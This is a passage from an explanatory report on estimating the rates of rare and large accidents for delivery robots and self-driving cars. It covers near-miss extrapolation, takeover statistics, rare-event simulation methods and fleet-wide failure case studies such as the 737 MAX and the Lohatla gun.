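The closest near misses matter most for the extrapolation, but they are the hardest to measure. If a camera can misplace a person by 10 cm, the estimated time to collision with a robot approaching at 1 m/s can be off by 0.1 seconds. That is a 10% error when the true time is 1 second, but a 100% error when it is 0.1 seconds.

*Shape without scale* (Qi, 2026) cites 2024 measurements by Joo and colleagues in which position errors made times to collision look too short overall and crash risk look too high. The closest near misses had by far the largest relative errors, and smoothing the data did not remove the problem.

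Qi proves that when the size and direction of the errors are unknown, an analyst can use such data to recover the shape, meaning how quickly near misses become rarer closer to contact, but not the rate at which dangerous ones occur.

The proof uses two cases that produce exactly the same data, so collecting more data cannot show which one is real. In one case, all true times to collision are three quarters as long as in the other, but the instrument stretches them by a third more, so the readings are identical. In Qi's example, the number of encounters below a given short time is proportional to the square of that time, so these encounters are (4/3)² = 1.78 times as frequent in the case with the shorter true times.

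A difference of 78% is small compared with the factor of 18 that came from the shape. But by the same formula, a calibration error of a factor of two in the times would change the rate by a factor of four.

To correct for the instrument's errors, the hypothetical company could measure them by driving its robots towards a dummy at known speeds and distances and comparing the readings with the true values. Qi proves that the rate can be recovered if the errors are known in enough detail, but only conjectures that all of this detail is necessary. The company could also use its count of contacts to correct the predicted rate.

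Comparing two software versions is easier than estimating an absolute rate. If the same robots make the same errors with both versions, and the curve keeps the same shape, the unknown factor cancels out. The comparison fails if the update changes how the robots measure distance.

### When serious accidents do not begin as near misses

Extreme value theory assumes that a collision is the same kind of event as a near miss, only closer. In many of the invented fleet's near misses, the robot detects someone late and brakes just in time. These near misses fit the assumption because the robot would have hit the person if it had detected them slightly later.

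A robot whose scanner and camera have both failed does not brake at all. In a year without such a double failure, every recorded near miss would come from a robot that could still stop. Even many accurately measured near misses would therefore contain no information about robots that cannot. Near misses with pedestrians also contain no information about a robot that stalls on a tram track, because it endangers the people on the tram and may never have come close to a pedestrian.

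Manuele similarly argued against Heinrich that, in Yorio and Moore's summary, deaths and severe injuries often occur without any warning from lesser accidents. The Ohio insurance claims contain a clear example. Back strains from lifting robot parts, however many there are, will not lead to a robot pinning somebody against a wall.

The analyst can reduce this problem by listing the ways a serious accident could happen and checking whether each one has near misses of its own. Late braking at doorways does, so the company can fit a separate curve to those encounters. It has to use the fault tree for double failures, and it could count how often robots stall on the tram track, whether or not a tram is coming.

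### Why fewer takeovers do not show that a car is safer

When companies test self-driving cars with a human at the wheel, they can count how often the driver takes over. The industry calls these takeovers disengagements, and California requires companies to report them. Disengagements are far more common than serious accidents, and some resemble near misses because the driver prevents a crash. The rate usually falls as the software improves, but extending that trend may not reliably predict when the car will be safe enough to drive alone.

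Zhao and colleagues explain that the number of takeovers can't be used to predict serious accidents, because it depends on the driver as well as the car. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, because they distrust the car or the ride is uncomfortable. They also miss dangerous moments that end without an accident. As the car improves, they may trust it more and pay less attention, so they miss a larger share of its errors.

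Suppose an update has these effects:

| Invented figures per million miles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the car | 100 | 80 |
| Errors that the driver corrects by taking over | 90 | 40 |
| Errors that nobody corrects | 10 | 40 |

Takeovers have fallen by 56%, but dangerous errors have fallen by only 20%. The test drives have become more dangerous, because four times as many errors go uncorrected. If investors or regulators judge a company by its takeover rate, the company has an incentive to tell its drivers to intervene less.

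Even if drivers caught every error, a falling trend would be poor evidence that the newest version is safe, which is what has to be decided. The trend can continue for years even though some updates make the car worse. A forecast based on earlier versions cannot show that the latest update has broken something until failures start to occur.

In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's takeovers and found the models useful for planning further tests. A forecast from such a model could also supply the initial confidence for a Bayesian calculation, but only after the company removes needless takeovers from the log and adds the dangerous moments that drivers missed. The model's forecasts would also have to be reliable at 99% confidence, and researchers have rarely checked whether they are.

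## Estimate rare failures in simulation

A company can also simulate serious accidents without hurting anyone. A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the people around it would move and, in many cases, what the robot's sensors would detect. It can include situations that produce no near misses, such as a robot whose scanner and camera have both stopped working. Engineers count the failures in the simulation, meaning any outcomes they want to avoid, such as the robot hitting a person.

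### Plain random simulation

In the simplest method, called Monte Carlo simulation, engineers draw an encounter at random, using frequencies measured in the real world. They run the robot's software through it and record whether the robot fails. After many runs, they divide the number of failures by the number of runs.

The result varies by chance. Its standard error, as a share of the true probability, is

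√((1 − p) / (N × p))

where p is the chance of failure and N is the number of runs. For rare failures, this is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures, so a standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If a robot fails in one encounter in a million, which would mean 20 failures a year in the invented fleet, the engineers need about 100 million runs.

How long that takes depends on the simulator. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator for driverless cars that runs up to 30 times as fast as real time on each processor. At that speed, a 30-second encounter takes one second, and 100 million encounters take 1,000 processors about 28 hours. But the simulations were about 15 times slower when the car steered by camera, because the computer had to draw every image. The same 100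 million encounters would then take more than two weeks, and a company that updates its robots every month would have to repeat the work after each update.

Showing only that the chance of failure is below one in a million takes fewer runs. By the 3/n rule, 3 million random runs without a failure are enough.

### Finding failures does not give their rate

Engineers can find failures much faster with a search program that changes a simulated encounter step by step, keeps the changes that bring the robot closer to a collision, and stops when it finds one. But if such a search finds 50 crashes in 10,000 runs, that doesn't mean the robot has a 0.5% chance of crashing, because the program selects dangerous encounters.

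The 50 crashes are compatible with almost any rate. If they all involve a child running out from behind a parked van, and the robot would crash this way in one of every 100,000 real encounters, the invented fleet would have 200 such crashes a year. If they all involve somebody falling off a ladder in front of the robot, and this happens once in a billion encounters, the fleet would have one every 50 years. The 50 crashes may also be slight variations of one crash. We can't infer the rate from a search that finds nothing either, because the 3/n rule applies only to random runs.

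Searching is still a good way to find errors to fix. O'Kelly and colleagues object that it does not show how likely each crash is, which engineers need to know to decide what to fix first. Several widely used search tools have this limitation, according to *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023).

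### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also makes dangerous encounters more common, but it keeps track of how much more common they are and corrects for it. Suppose that in one encounter in 100,000, somebody steps out of a doorway just ahead of the invented robot on wet paving, and that the robot hits one in ten of these people. It then hits somebody this way in one encounter in a million. The engineers can estimate this chance in four steps:

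1. **Change the probabilities.** They put a wet doorway in half of the runs and draw the other half from ordinary encounters.
2. **Run the simulation.** In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 contain a wet doorway, and the robot hits somebody in about 100 of them.
3. **Weight each failure.** The weight is the true probability of the encounter divided by its simulated probability, or 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002.
4. **Average over all runs.** The 100 weights add up to 0.002, and dividing by 2,000 runs gives one in a million.

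The standard error is about 10%, the same as for 100 million plain runs.

However, the engineers had to know that wet doorways were dangerous. Suppose the robot also hits people when low sun shines into its camera, and that these collisions are as likely as the ones in wet doorways, so the true total is two in a million. The 1,000 ordinary runs have only about a one in 1,000 chance of including a collision caused by the sun. In 999 studies out of 1,000, the engineers would report about one in a million, with an apparent standard error of 10%. In the remaining study, a single collision with a weight of 2 would raise the estimate to about one in 1,000. The estimate is right on average over many studies, but almost every study reports only about half the true probability. If the engineers had left low sun out of the simulation, every study would miss the collisions it causes.

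Ideally, we would simulate only failures, in proportion to their true probabilities. A single run would then give the exact probability of failure, but choosing runs this way requires already knowing that probability. O'Kelly and colleagues approach this ideal gradually. They start with ordinary traffic, pick out the most dangerous 1% of runs, shift the simulated probabilities towards those runs, and repeat.

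They tested this on a simulated 2 km stretch of the I-80 highway in California, with one driverless car and five other cars. The other cars used software that had learned to imitate human drivers from videos of that road. Each run counted as dangerous if the time to collision, measured from the centre of the driverless car, fell below a threshold. These are the results for a car that steered by lidar, in dangerous runs per million, with standard errors:

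| Time to collision below | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 seconds | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The gain is smaller than it looks, because the search for better probabilities took another 500,000 runs. Using all 600,000 runs for plain simulation would have produced smaller standard errors than importance sampling did at all four thresholds. Importance sampling did better with a car that steered by camera. The search took only 20,000 runs, and the standard errors were less than half those of plain simulation at three of four thresholds.

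The importance sampling estimates may also be too low. Across the two cars, they were lower than those from the largest plain simulation at seven of the eight thresholds. At one threshold for the camera car, importance sampling gave 190 per million, compared with 432 from plain simulation. The eight comparisons overlap, since a run below 0.14 seconds is also below 0.20, and chance could explain part of the pattern. But the method would also tend to give lower estimates if it rarely sampled some kinds of dangerous situation, like the low sun in the invented example.

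### Train the traffic to be dangerous

Importance sampling gets harder as encounters get longer. The weight of a run is a product of ratios, one for each decision by each simulated driver. If each of 100 decisions raises or lowers the weight by 10%, the weights can range from about 0.00003 to 14,000, and a few runs account for most of the result.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by changing as few of the simulated drivers' decisions as possible. Most of the drivers always behave like those in recorded traffic. A neural network sets the probability that the most critical driver makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The team trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible, which removed 99.3% of the data in one training task.

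The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

For the last two rows, a real Lincoln drove on an empty track while its computer received data about virtual cars around it. The figures for ordinary traffic in those rows are calculated, because nobody could do 25 million test drives.

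On the 400 m highway, the car crashed in about one in 300 tests with trained traffic and one in 6 million with ordinary traffic. Without weighting, the tests with trained traffic would overstate the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test. That precision was limited because the 234 million tests with ordinary traffic contained only about 37 crashes, so the crash rate for ordinary traffic could be off by about a third.

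In another version of the training, the network learned from the dangerous traffic it was producing. Crashes became more and more frequent during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the training data with a fixed set of probabilities.

### Splitting

Splitting divides the path to a failure into stages without changing the probabilities. Suppose a collision has six stages, such as coming within 2 metres of somebody, then within 1 metre, and so on until contact. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage goes on to the next, the chance of contact is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

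1. The engineers run 5,400 random encounters, and about 540 reach the first stage.
2. They save each of these at the moment it gets there. From the saved moments they start 5,400 new runs, with new random events from then on.
3. They repeat this until the sixth stage and multiply the six observed shares.

If the runs are independent, the squared relative error is the sum of the squared errors of the stages:

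6 × (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 5,400) = 0.01

Reaching a standard error of 10% therefore takes 6 × 5,400 = 32,400 runs, compared with 100 million for plain simulation. The choice of stages matters little in this ideal case. With 20 stages, each with a probability of one half, it would take about 40,000 runs.

In practice, runs that start from the same saved moment share a history, so they are not independent, and the true error is larger than the formula gives. The engineers also have to find stages with suitable probabilities, which they do not know beforehand. Most importantly, the stages must lead towards the failures that matter. If a person trips and falls in front of the robot from 3 metres away, the encounter looks harmless until the last moment, so splitting may discard it at the first stage. Splitting also does not help with failures that come without warning, because they have no intermediate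 stages.

Scher and colleagues use a related method for robots with random errors in their sensors or motors. They score how close each run came to breaking a written rule, then relax the rule until about half of all runs break it. They tighten the rule again in steps, each time generating new random errors that still break the current version. They tested the method on tasks where failures were common enough to check with plain simulation:

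| Simulated task | Chance of failure, splitting | Chance of failure, plain |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges into traffic with a noisy lidar | 0.5% | 0.4% ± 0.05 |
| Small plane lands on a wire from an uncertain starting point | 0.85% | 0.60% ± 0.08 |
| Small plane lands on a wire with noisy controls | 0.026% | 0.13% ± 0.02 |

In the last task, splitting underestimated the failure rate by about four fifths. Plain simulation produced about 65 failures in 50,000 runs, whereas the splitting estimate implies 13, and chance cannot explain the difference. Scher and colleagues warn that the method may not work well when failures are abrupt and sparse, which may explain the underestimate.

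They also prove a limit on the error for simpler systems. With ten stages and 250 independent runs per stage, there is at most a 0.25% chance that the estimate is more than twice the true probability. This limit covers only overestimates, but engineers usually worry more about estimates that are too low, like the one for the plane.

The plane example also shows why fast methods are hard to check. Engineers need them most when failures are too rare for plain simulation, so they cannot use plain simulation to check the results. It makes sense to test the method first on a version of the task where failures are more common, for instance with noisier sensors, and to run it several times from different starting points. Large differences between the runs would suggest that the estimate is unreliable, but similar results would not prove it correct, since every run could miss the same failures.

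### Robots with learned general-purpose policies

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. Many new robots use general-purpose policies, which learn from large numbers of demonstrations and can attempt many tasks on instruction, such as "put the tomato into the box". *AutoEval* (2025) notes that a single trial on a real robot may take a few minutes, but testing one version of a policy thoroughly can take days. It describes a system that automates this testing. *X2Real* (2026) adds that developers have to compare many versions with a limited number of robots, and proposes simulation as a supplement to real tests.

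Simulators can predict the average success of such policies quite well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a test of six policies on the same 90 tasks. The simulator was a learned model that generated predicted video, and a language model classified each video as a success or failure. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is good evidence that the simulator can rank policies, but it is based on only six of them, and the correlation would be just as high if every predicted rate were half the real one.

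Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the simulator with a small number of real trials. They run some trials both on the real robot and in the simulator, then calculate

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The first average uses all the simulated trials, and the second uses only the pairs. If a policy scores 80% in 2,000 simulated trials, but the real robot scores 10 percentage points lower than the simulated one in the paired trials, the estimate is 70%.

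Their robot arm had to pick up toy kitchen items and put them down in the right place. For a policy trained on a single task, they paired 60 real objects with simulated copies and added 700 simulated objects. The simulations narrowed the 90% interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, a precision that would have taken over 25% more real trials to reach without simulation. Adding more simulations soon stopped helping, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

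Choosing the real trials more carefully saves a similar amount. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method that uses the results so far to pick the next trial that should be most informative. It typically saves 20 to 40 trials out of a budget of 100.

These savings help measure how well a robot does its job, but not how often it causes rare accidents. If a policy injures somebody in one trial in a million, 60 real trials will almost certainly contain no injury, so they cannot correct a simulator that gives the wrong rate. By the 3/n rule, 60 trials without an injury only show that the chance of an injury per trial is below about 5%.

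### Does the simulator match the world?

All these methods estimate the failure rate of a simulated robot, which may differ from that of the real one. Simulators can get friction, lighting and contact between objects wrong, and a learned policy can be sensitive to small differences.

Small inaccuracies in a simulator distort estimates of rare failures much more than estimates of common ones. Suppose a robot's errors in judging distance follow a bell curve, and it hits somebody whenever an error is large enough. If the real errors are spread 10% more widely than the simulated ones, a collision rate of 10% per encounter in simulation becomes about 12% in reality, but a rate of one in a million becomes about eight in a million. A simulator that predicts success rates accurately can therefore be badly wrong about the rate of rare accidents.

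Engineers can improve simulation by measuring the mismatch, as in the paired trials, and by replacing the least reliable parts with real ones, as in the test of a real car among virtual traffic. But that car still reacted to simulated drivers, and the results of the paired trials depended heavily on the task. When Badithela and colleagues tested a general-purpose policy with objects in four starting positions, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59. When they left out the hardest position, it fell to about −0.05, and the simulator became useless for improving the estimate. The simulated scores apparently reflected the greater difficulty of that position, but did not predict the smaller differences among the rest.

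Driving simulators are less well validated than the large speed-ups suggest. O'Kelly and colleagues and Feng and colleagues compared their fast methods with ordinary simulated traffic, which tests whether the sampling works but not whether real cars would crash at the same rate. Feng and colleagues treat the results in ordinary simulated traffic as representative of the real world because the traffic model comes from recorded driving. That is a reason to trust the model, but not a test of its accuracy. The comparison of simulated near misses with police records in Leeds did use real crashes, but only 17.

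### Are the assumed situations realistic?

Even a perfect simulator gives the wrong rate if it draws encounters from the wrong distribution. The methods need the true probability of each encounter, either to draw it at random or to calculate its weight. Scher and colleagues assume that engineers know the distribution of errors, and say that finding it is a separate research topic. Salako and Muhammad note that importance sampling and similar methods typically depend on fully specified distributions, detailed data or validated simulation models.

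In practice, the distribution is partly a guess. In the I-80 experiment, the other drivers' behaviour came from recordings, but the researchers themselves chose the distributions of the cars' starting speeds and positions. The recordings contained only human drivers, so they could not show how people behave around a driverless car. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but left out the weather.

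O'Kelly and colleagues reply that their method can find dangerous situations efficiently even if the distribution is wrong. That is a good defence of using the method to search for such situations, but it doesn't make the estimated rate correct.

A better remedy is to measure the distribution and recalculate. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), from an American transport research centre, describes sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record the speed and direction of cars and pedestrians for such simulations. If the invented company finds that wet doorways are three times as common as it assumed, it can triple their weights and recalculate the rate from its existing runs. This works only for situations the simulation includes, so the company still has to add an allowance for types it has never seen.

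The company can also test the simulator and the distribution together against its own accident record. Its robots touch people about 180 times in 20 million encounters, or 9 times in a million, so it could predict the number of contacts with a standard error of 10% by running about 11 million plain simulated encounters. This is a much stricter test than comparing success rates. In the bell-curve example, real contacts would be about five times as frequent as simulated ones, which the company would almost certainly notice. But as with near misses, a match would not validate the predictions for other kinds of accident, such as a robot stalling on a tram track.

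## Estimate accidents in which many robots fail or many people are hurt

A simulator that runs one encounter at a time can estimate how many injuries to expect in a year, but not whether they will happen separately or together. Accidents that hurt many people at once need a separate estimate, because their causes may not appear in a record of single injuries.

### Four routes to a large accident

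| Route | Example in the invented fleet | What limits the number of people hurt |
|---|---|---|
| One powerful machine among many people | A robot rolls down a steep street into a bus queue | How many people are within reach |
| One error repeated before anyone stops it | A robot with a dead scanner keeps delivering all day | How soon somebody notices |
| One cause shared by the whole fleet | A faulty update reaches all 1,000 robots overnight | How many robots have the fault, and for how long |
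| A chain through other systems | Stalled robots block a street that an ambulance needs | How much the other system depends on that street |

A 60 kg delivery robot can hardly hurt more than a few people in one collision, so the invented company should worry mainly about the other three routes. For repeated errors and shared causes, the expected number of people hurt is

robots affected × encounters per hour × hours until somebody stops them × chance of injury per encounter

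Suppose a faulty update makes the robots malfunction in one encounter in 20, and one malfunction in 100 puts somebody in hospital. A single robot with this fault would cause an average of 0.05 such injuries in ten hours. If all 1,000 robots had it, they would cause an average of five an hour, or 50 in ten hours. Stopping the fleet after one hour would prevent 45 of those 50.

Harm that robot failures cause indirectly, by disrupting other systems, needs a separate calculation. Suppose a network failure strands the robots for an hour, during which the city's ambulances make 100 journeys. If stranded robots delay one journey in 100, and one such delay in 50 causes a death, each network failure causes an average of 0.02 deaths. The company might never learn of such a death, because no robot touched the person who died.

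### Two dangers with the same average

Suppose the fleet of 1,000 robots faces two dangers. The first is that a robot's brake gives way on a slope and injures one person. Each robot has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of this each year. The second is that the company releases the faulty update, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would injure 50 people. Brake failures cause an average of 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5 injuries a year, and the update also causes an average of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5.

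| | Brake failures | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Average injuries a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a year without injuries | 61% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more injuries in a year | About 1 in 6 billion | 1% |
| Chance of at least one such year in ten | Practically zero | About 10% |

An insurer that looked only at the average would charge the same premium for both, but a city that can treat only a few injured people a day needs the figures in the last two rows.

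A shared cause determines the chance of a large accident even when it adds little to the average number of injuries. If the update had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, it would account for 0.05 injuries a year, a tenth of the original average. The chance of ten or more injuries would still be about 0.1% a year, millions of times higher than the chance from brake failures.

### Why small accidents do not reveal the difference

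Robots in the hypothetical fleet touch people about 180 times a year, mostly because they detect somebody late or misjudge a distance. Until a bad update goes out, these contacts would be equally frequent whether the company checks its updates well or badly. The record of small accidents is therefore almost no help in estimating how likely a bad update is.

The injury record can even be misleading. The chance of five years without an injury is 8% if brake failures are the only danger, and 95% if the only danger is a faulty update, which can injure 50 people at once. A manager might take the clean record as evidence of a safe fleet, although it is 12 times as likely if the danger is the faulty update. By the 3/n rule, showing that the yearly chance of an accident from a faulty update is below 1% would take 300 years without one.

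Counting errors in updates is more useful. Suppose the company releases 12 updates a year, one in 50 contains an error this dangerous, and testing catches 23 of every 24 of these errors. The chance that such an error reaches the fleet is then about 12 × 1/50 × 1/24 = 1% a year.

The company could estimate the share of errors its tests catch by planting some in trial versions. If the tests caught 23 of 24 planted errors, the true share missed could plausibly be from 0.1% to 21%. The yearly chance would then be between about 0.03% and 5%, assuming that the figure of one in 50 is right and that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. This range is wide, but the company could get it in weeks instead of centuries.

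### Causes that reach a whole fleet

An error in shared software can disable many robots at the same time if something triggers it in all of them at once, just as a shared cause can disable two channels in one robot. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes eight F-22 fighter jets on their first deployment to the Pacific. All their onboard computers shut down when they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Although the date line was well known, testing had not revealed its effect on the software.

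An event outside the fleet can also make many robots fail together. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service. It said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

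An average can hide this problem too. Suppose each of the 1,000 invented robots needs two minutes of remote help once every 50 hours. The company then gets 20 requests an hour on average, which is less than one person's work. If a power cut makes every robot request help every ten minutes, the company gets 6,000 requests an hour and needs 200 people. A company that had planned for independent requests would have far too few staff.

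Waymo's June 2026 recall involved a design shortcoming in all its driverless cars. Waymo updated them within 13 days, but a faulty update could spread just as fast. The cars drive 4 million miles a week, so an update that caused one additional serious crash per million miles would cause about four in its first full week across the fleet. Releasing updates in stages limits the number of additional crashes.

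A security breach can also be a shared cause. Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues (2018), in *Robot Hazards*, warn that an intruder who controls one robot could use it to reach others with the same network and configuration. They work for a robot security company, which stands to gain from the warning, but their reasoning is sound. The frequency of break-ins is as hard to estimate as that of burglaries, but a company can estimate the consequences as it would for a faulty update. It should report these estimates separately from those for accidents caused by malfunctions.

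### The South African anti-aircraft gun

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla. *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, describes eight guns standing 20 metres apart and firing at ground targets. The gun on the far right stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left and fired 15 to 20 shots along the line of guns in under a second.

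It is doubtful whether the gun counted as a robot that day, because the crews were using manual mode, in which they clamp the barrel in position. In electric mode, a computer keeps the moving barrels within set boundaries. Some people initially suspected the software, but Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reports that Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist, thought a mechanical failure was more likely.

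The board of inquiry also blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the board found a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Some details remain disputed. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that the burst was eight shells in two seconds. He quotes Richard Young, a defence IT expert, who believed the gun lacked end-stops, which would have kept it from turning too far. Young called this negligence, but the board and the police ruled negligence out.

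Neither the minister's statement nor the reported findings include an earlier estimate of how often such a gun might swing out of control. Another battery had done the same exercise two days before, and each of its eight guns had fired 500 to 800 rounds without trouble. By the 3/n rule, those 4,000 to 6,400 rounds show only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,300 to 2,100 rounds. At the speed of the fatal burst, a gun can fire that many rounds in a minute or two.

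Inspecting the guns would have been much more informative. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. If those pins had sheared before the exercise, and the army had picked its eight guns at random, there was an 87% chance that at least one of the eight had a sheared pin. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but according to Lekota, the manufacturer never told South Africa.

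One burst killed as many people as robots in American workplaces killed in almost six years, at the average rate in Layne's data. An analyst estimating the severity of robot accidents from ordinary factory records would have found no accident like it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX airliner has human pilots, but its crashes show how an automatic control function can fail across a fleet. The function, MCAS, pushed the nose down in certain conditions so that the aircraft would feel to pilots like an older 737. Fortune (2020) reports that in both crashes a single failed sensor wrongly triggered MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down. The pilots could have disabled it with two switches, but they became confused and lost control. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that 189 people died on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on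 an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.

The crashes combined faults with the design insufficiency of relying on a single sensor. The Lion Air aircraft had a refurbished sensor whose reading was wrong by 21 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. An alert that should have warned pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, and several Boeing employees knew this.

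Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a wrong activation. In its hazard assessments, it had concluded that a reaction time of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic. In a simulator test in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took longer than that. Boeing did not report this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Any estimate based on Boeing's assumption would have understated the chance that a sensor failure would lead to a crash.

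FlightGlobal reports that after the first crash, an FAA analysis dated 3 December 2018 predicted as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, assuming 4,800 aircraft and no fix for the flaw. Good Morning America describes the forecast as more than 15 crashes over about 45 years. At the average death toll of the two actual crashes, 15 more would have killed about 2,600 people.

The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying. It had issued a safety directive in November, and American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that the agency accepted Boeing's proposed redesign before the second crash. The government's Inspector General later found that the FAA's steps after the accidents broadly followed its risk-assessment process, according to HSToday. But in February 2019, a senior FAA official described the first crash to members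 of Congress as a "one off", which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of about 15 more crashes.

Fifteen crashes in 45 years is an average of one every three years. At that rate, the chance of another crash in the 132 days between the two crashes would have been 11%. But most of the 4,800 aircraft had not been built yet. If a tenth of them were flying, the chance would have been only about 1.2%. The second crash was either very bad luck or a sign that the forecast was much too low. The FAA might have thought it could wait because a high total over 45 years can mean a low risk during the months it takes to fix the software.

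The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that investigators identified seven safety issues that contributed to the accidents. Boeing's revised software uses two flight control computers at once instead of one.

### How much damage before somebody intervenes?

Scharre argues that the severity of a failure depends on a system's damage potential, meaning the damage it can do before a person corrects it. He compares three weapons that could use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. One existing missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a flying weapon that searches for radars itself, can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more opportunity to find a wrong target. A hypothetical drone with several missiles could keep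 hitting wrong targets until it ran out. All three could misidentify a given object equally often but cause very different amounts of harm.

Scharre says an analyst should also add up the damage potential of all identical systems in operation, because they probably share the same software errors. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to all make exactly the same terrible mistake that one soldier can make, he says.

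This is right about software, but it overstates how independently people act when they use the same machine. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing both crews. In the Tornado's case, the Patriot's software misclassified the aircraft as a missile, the system that identifies friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot anyway. An army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". If most operators trust the software this way, requiring their approval will not stop many of its errors. The crews in both 737 MAX crashes also lost control after the same automatic behaviour.

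The Patriot record also shows that the estimated rate of a rare accident depends heavily on the measure of exposure. Two of the system's 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, a rate army investigators called unacceptable. A commander deciding whether to approve a shot needs this figure. But a pilot deciding whether to fly needs the rate per mission. Friendly aircraft flew 41,000 missions during the invasion, so the Patriots shot down only one aircraft per 20,500 missions.

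Scharre recognises that people often cannot intervene in time. He says a steering wheel gives an inattentive driver an illusion of control when a driverless car is moving fast in dense traffic. In the formula for the number of people hurt, a human supervisor helps only by reducing the hours until the robots stop. A supervisor could prevent most of the 50 injuries from a faulty update in the hypothetical fleet, but could not have stopped a gun that did all its damage within a second.

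### Are large accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have large accidents, however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways that nobody can fully foresee, and they are tightly coupled. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) explains tight coupling as having no slack between two parts, so that whatever happens to one directly affects the other.

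Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. The backup pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost a billion dollars.

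Each failure was ordinary, and engineers could have prevented it if they had thought of it. Perrow argues that a complex plant has too many possible combinations of failures for anyone to list, so a fault tree will leave some out. If the plant is also tightly coupled, the operators have no time to work out what is happening.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, chart technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled, universities are complex but loosely coupled, and most manufacturing is fairly simple and loosely coupled. A delivery fleet is harder to place because its robots are loosely coupled on the pavement, where one can break down without affecting the rest, but tightly coupled through the software and remote staff they share. Bianchi and colleagues recommend keeping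 coupling low. For example, if a car combined its driving software with a language model, they would have the user confirm an operation before the car carried it out.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises the common features of these organisations, including redundancy, continuous training, and a culture in which people watch for small problems. Perrow argued that an organisation cannot combine the central control that tightly coupled systems need with the local decisions that complex systems need. These researchers say it can, if everyone shares the same priorities and local staff are free to act on them.

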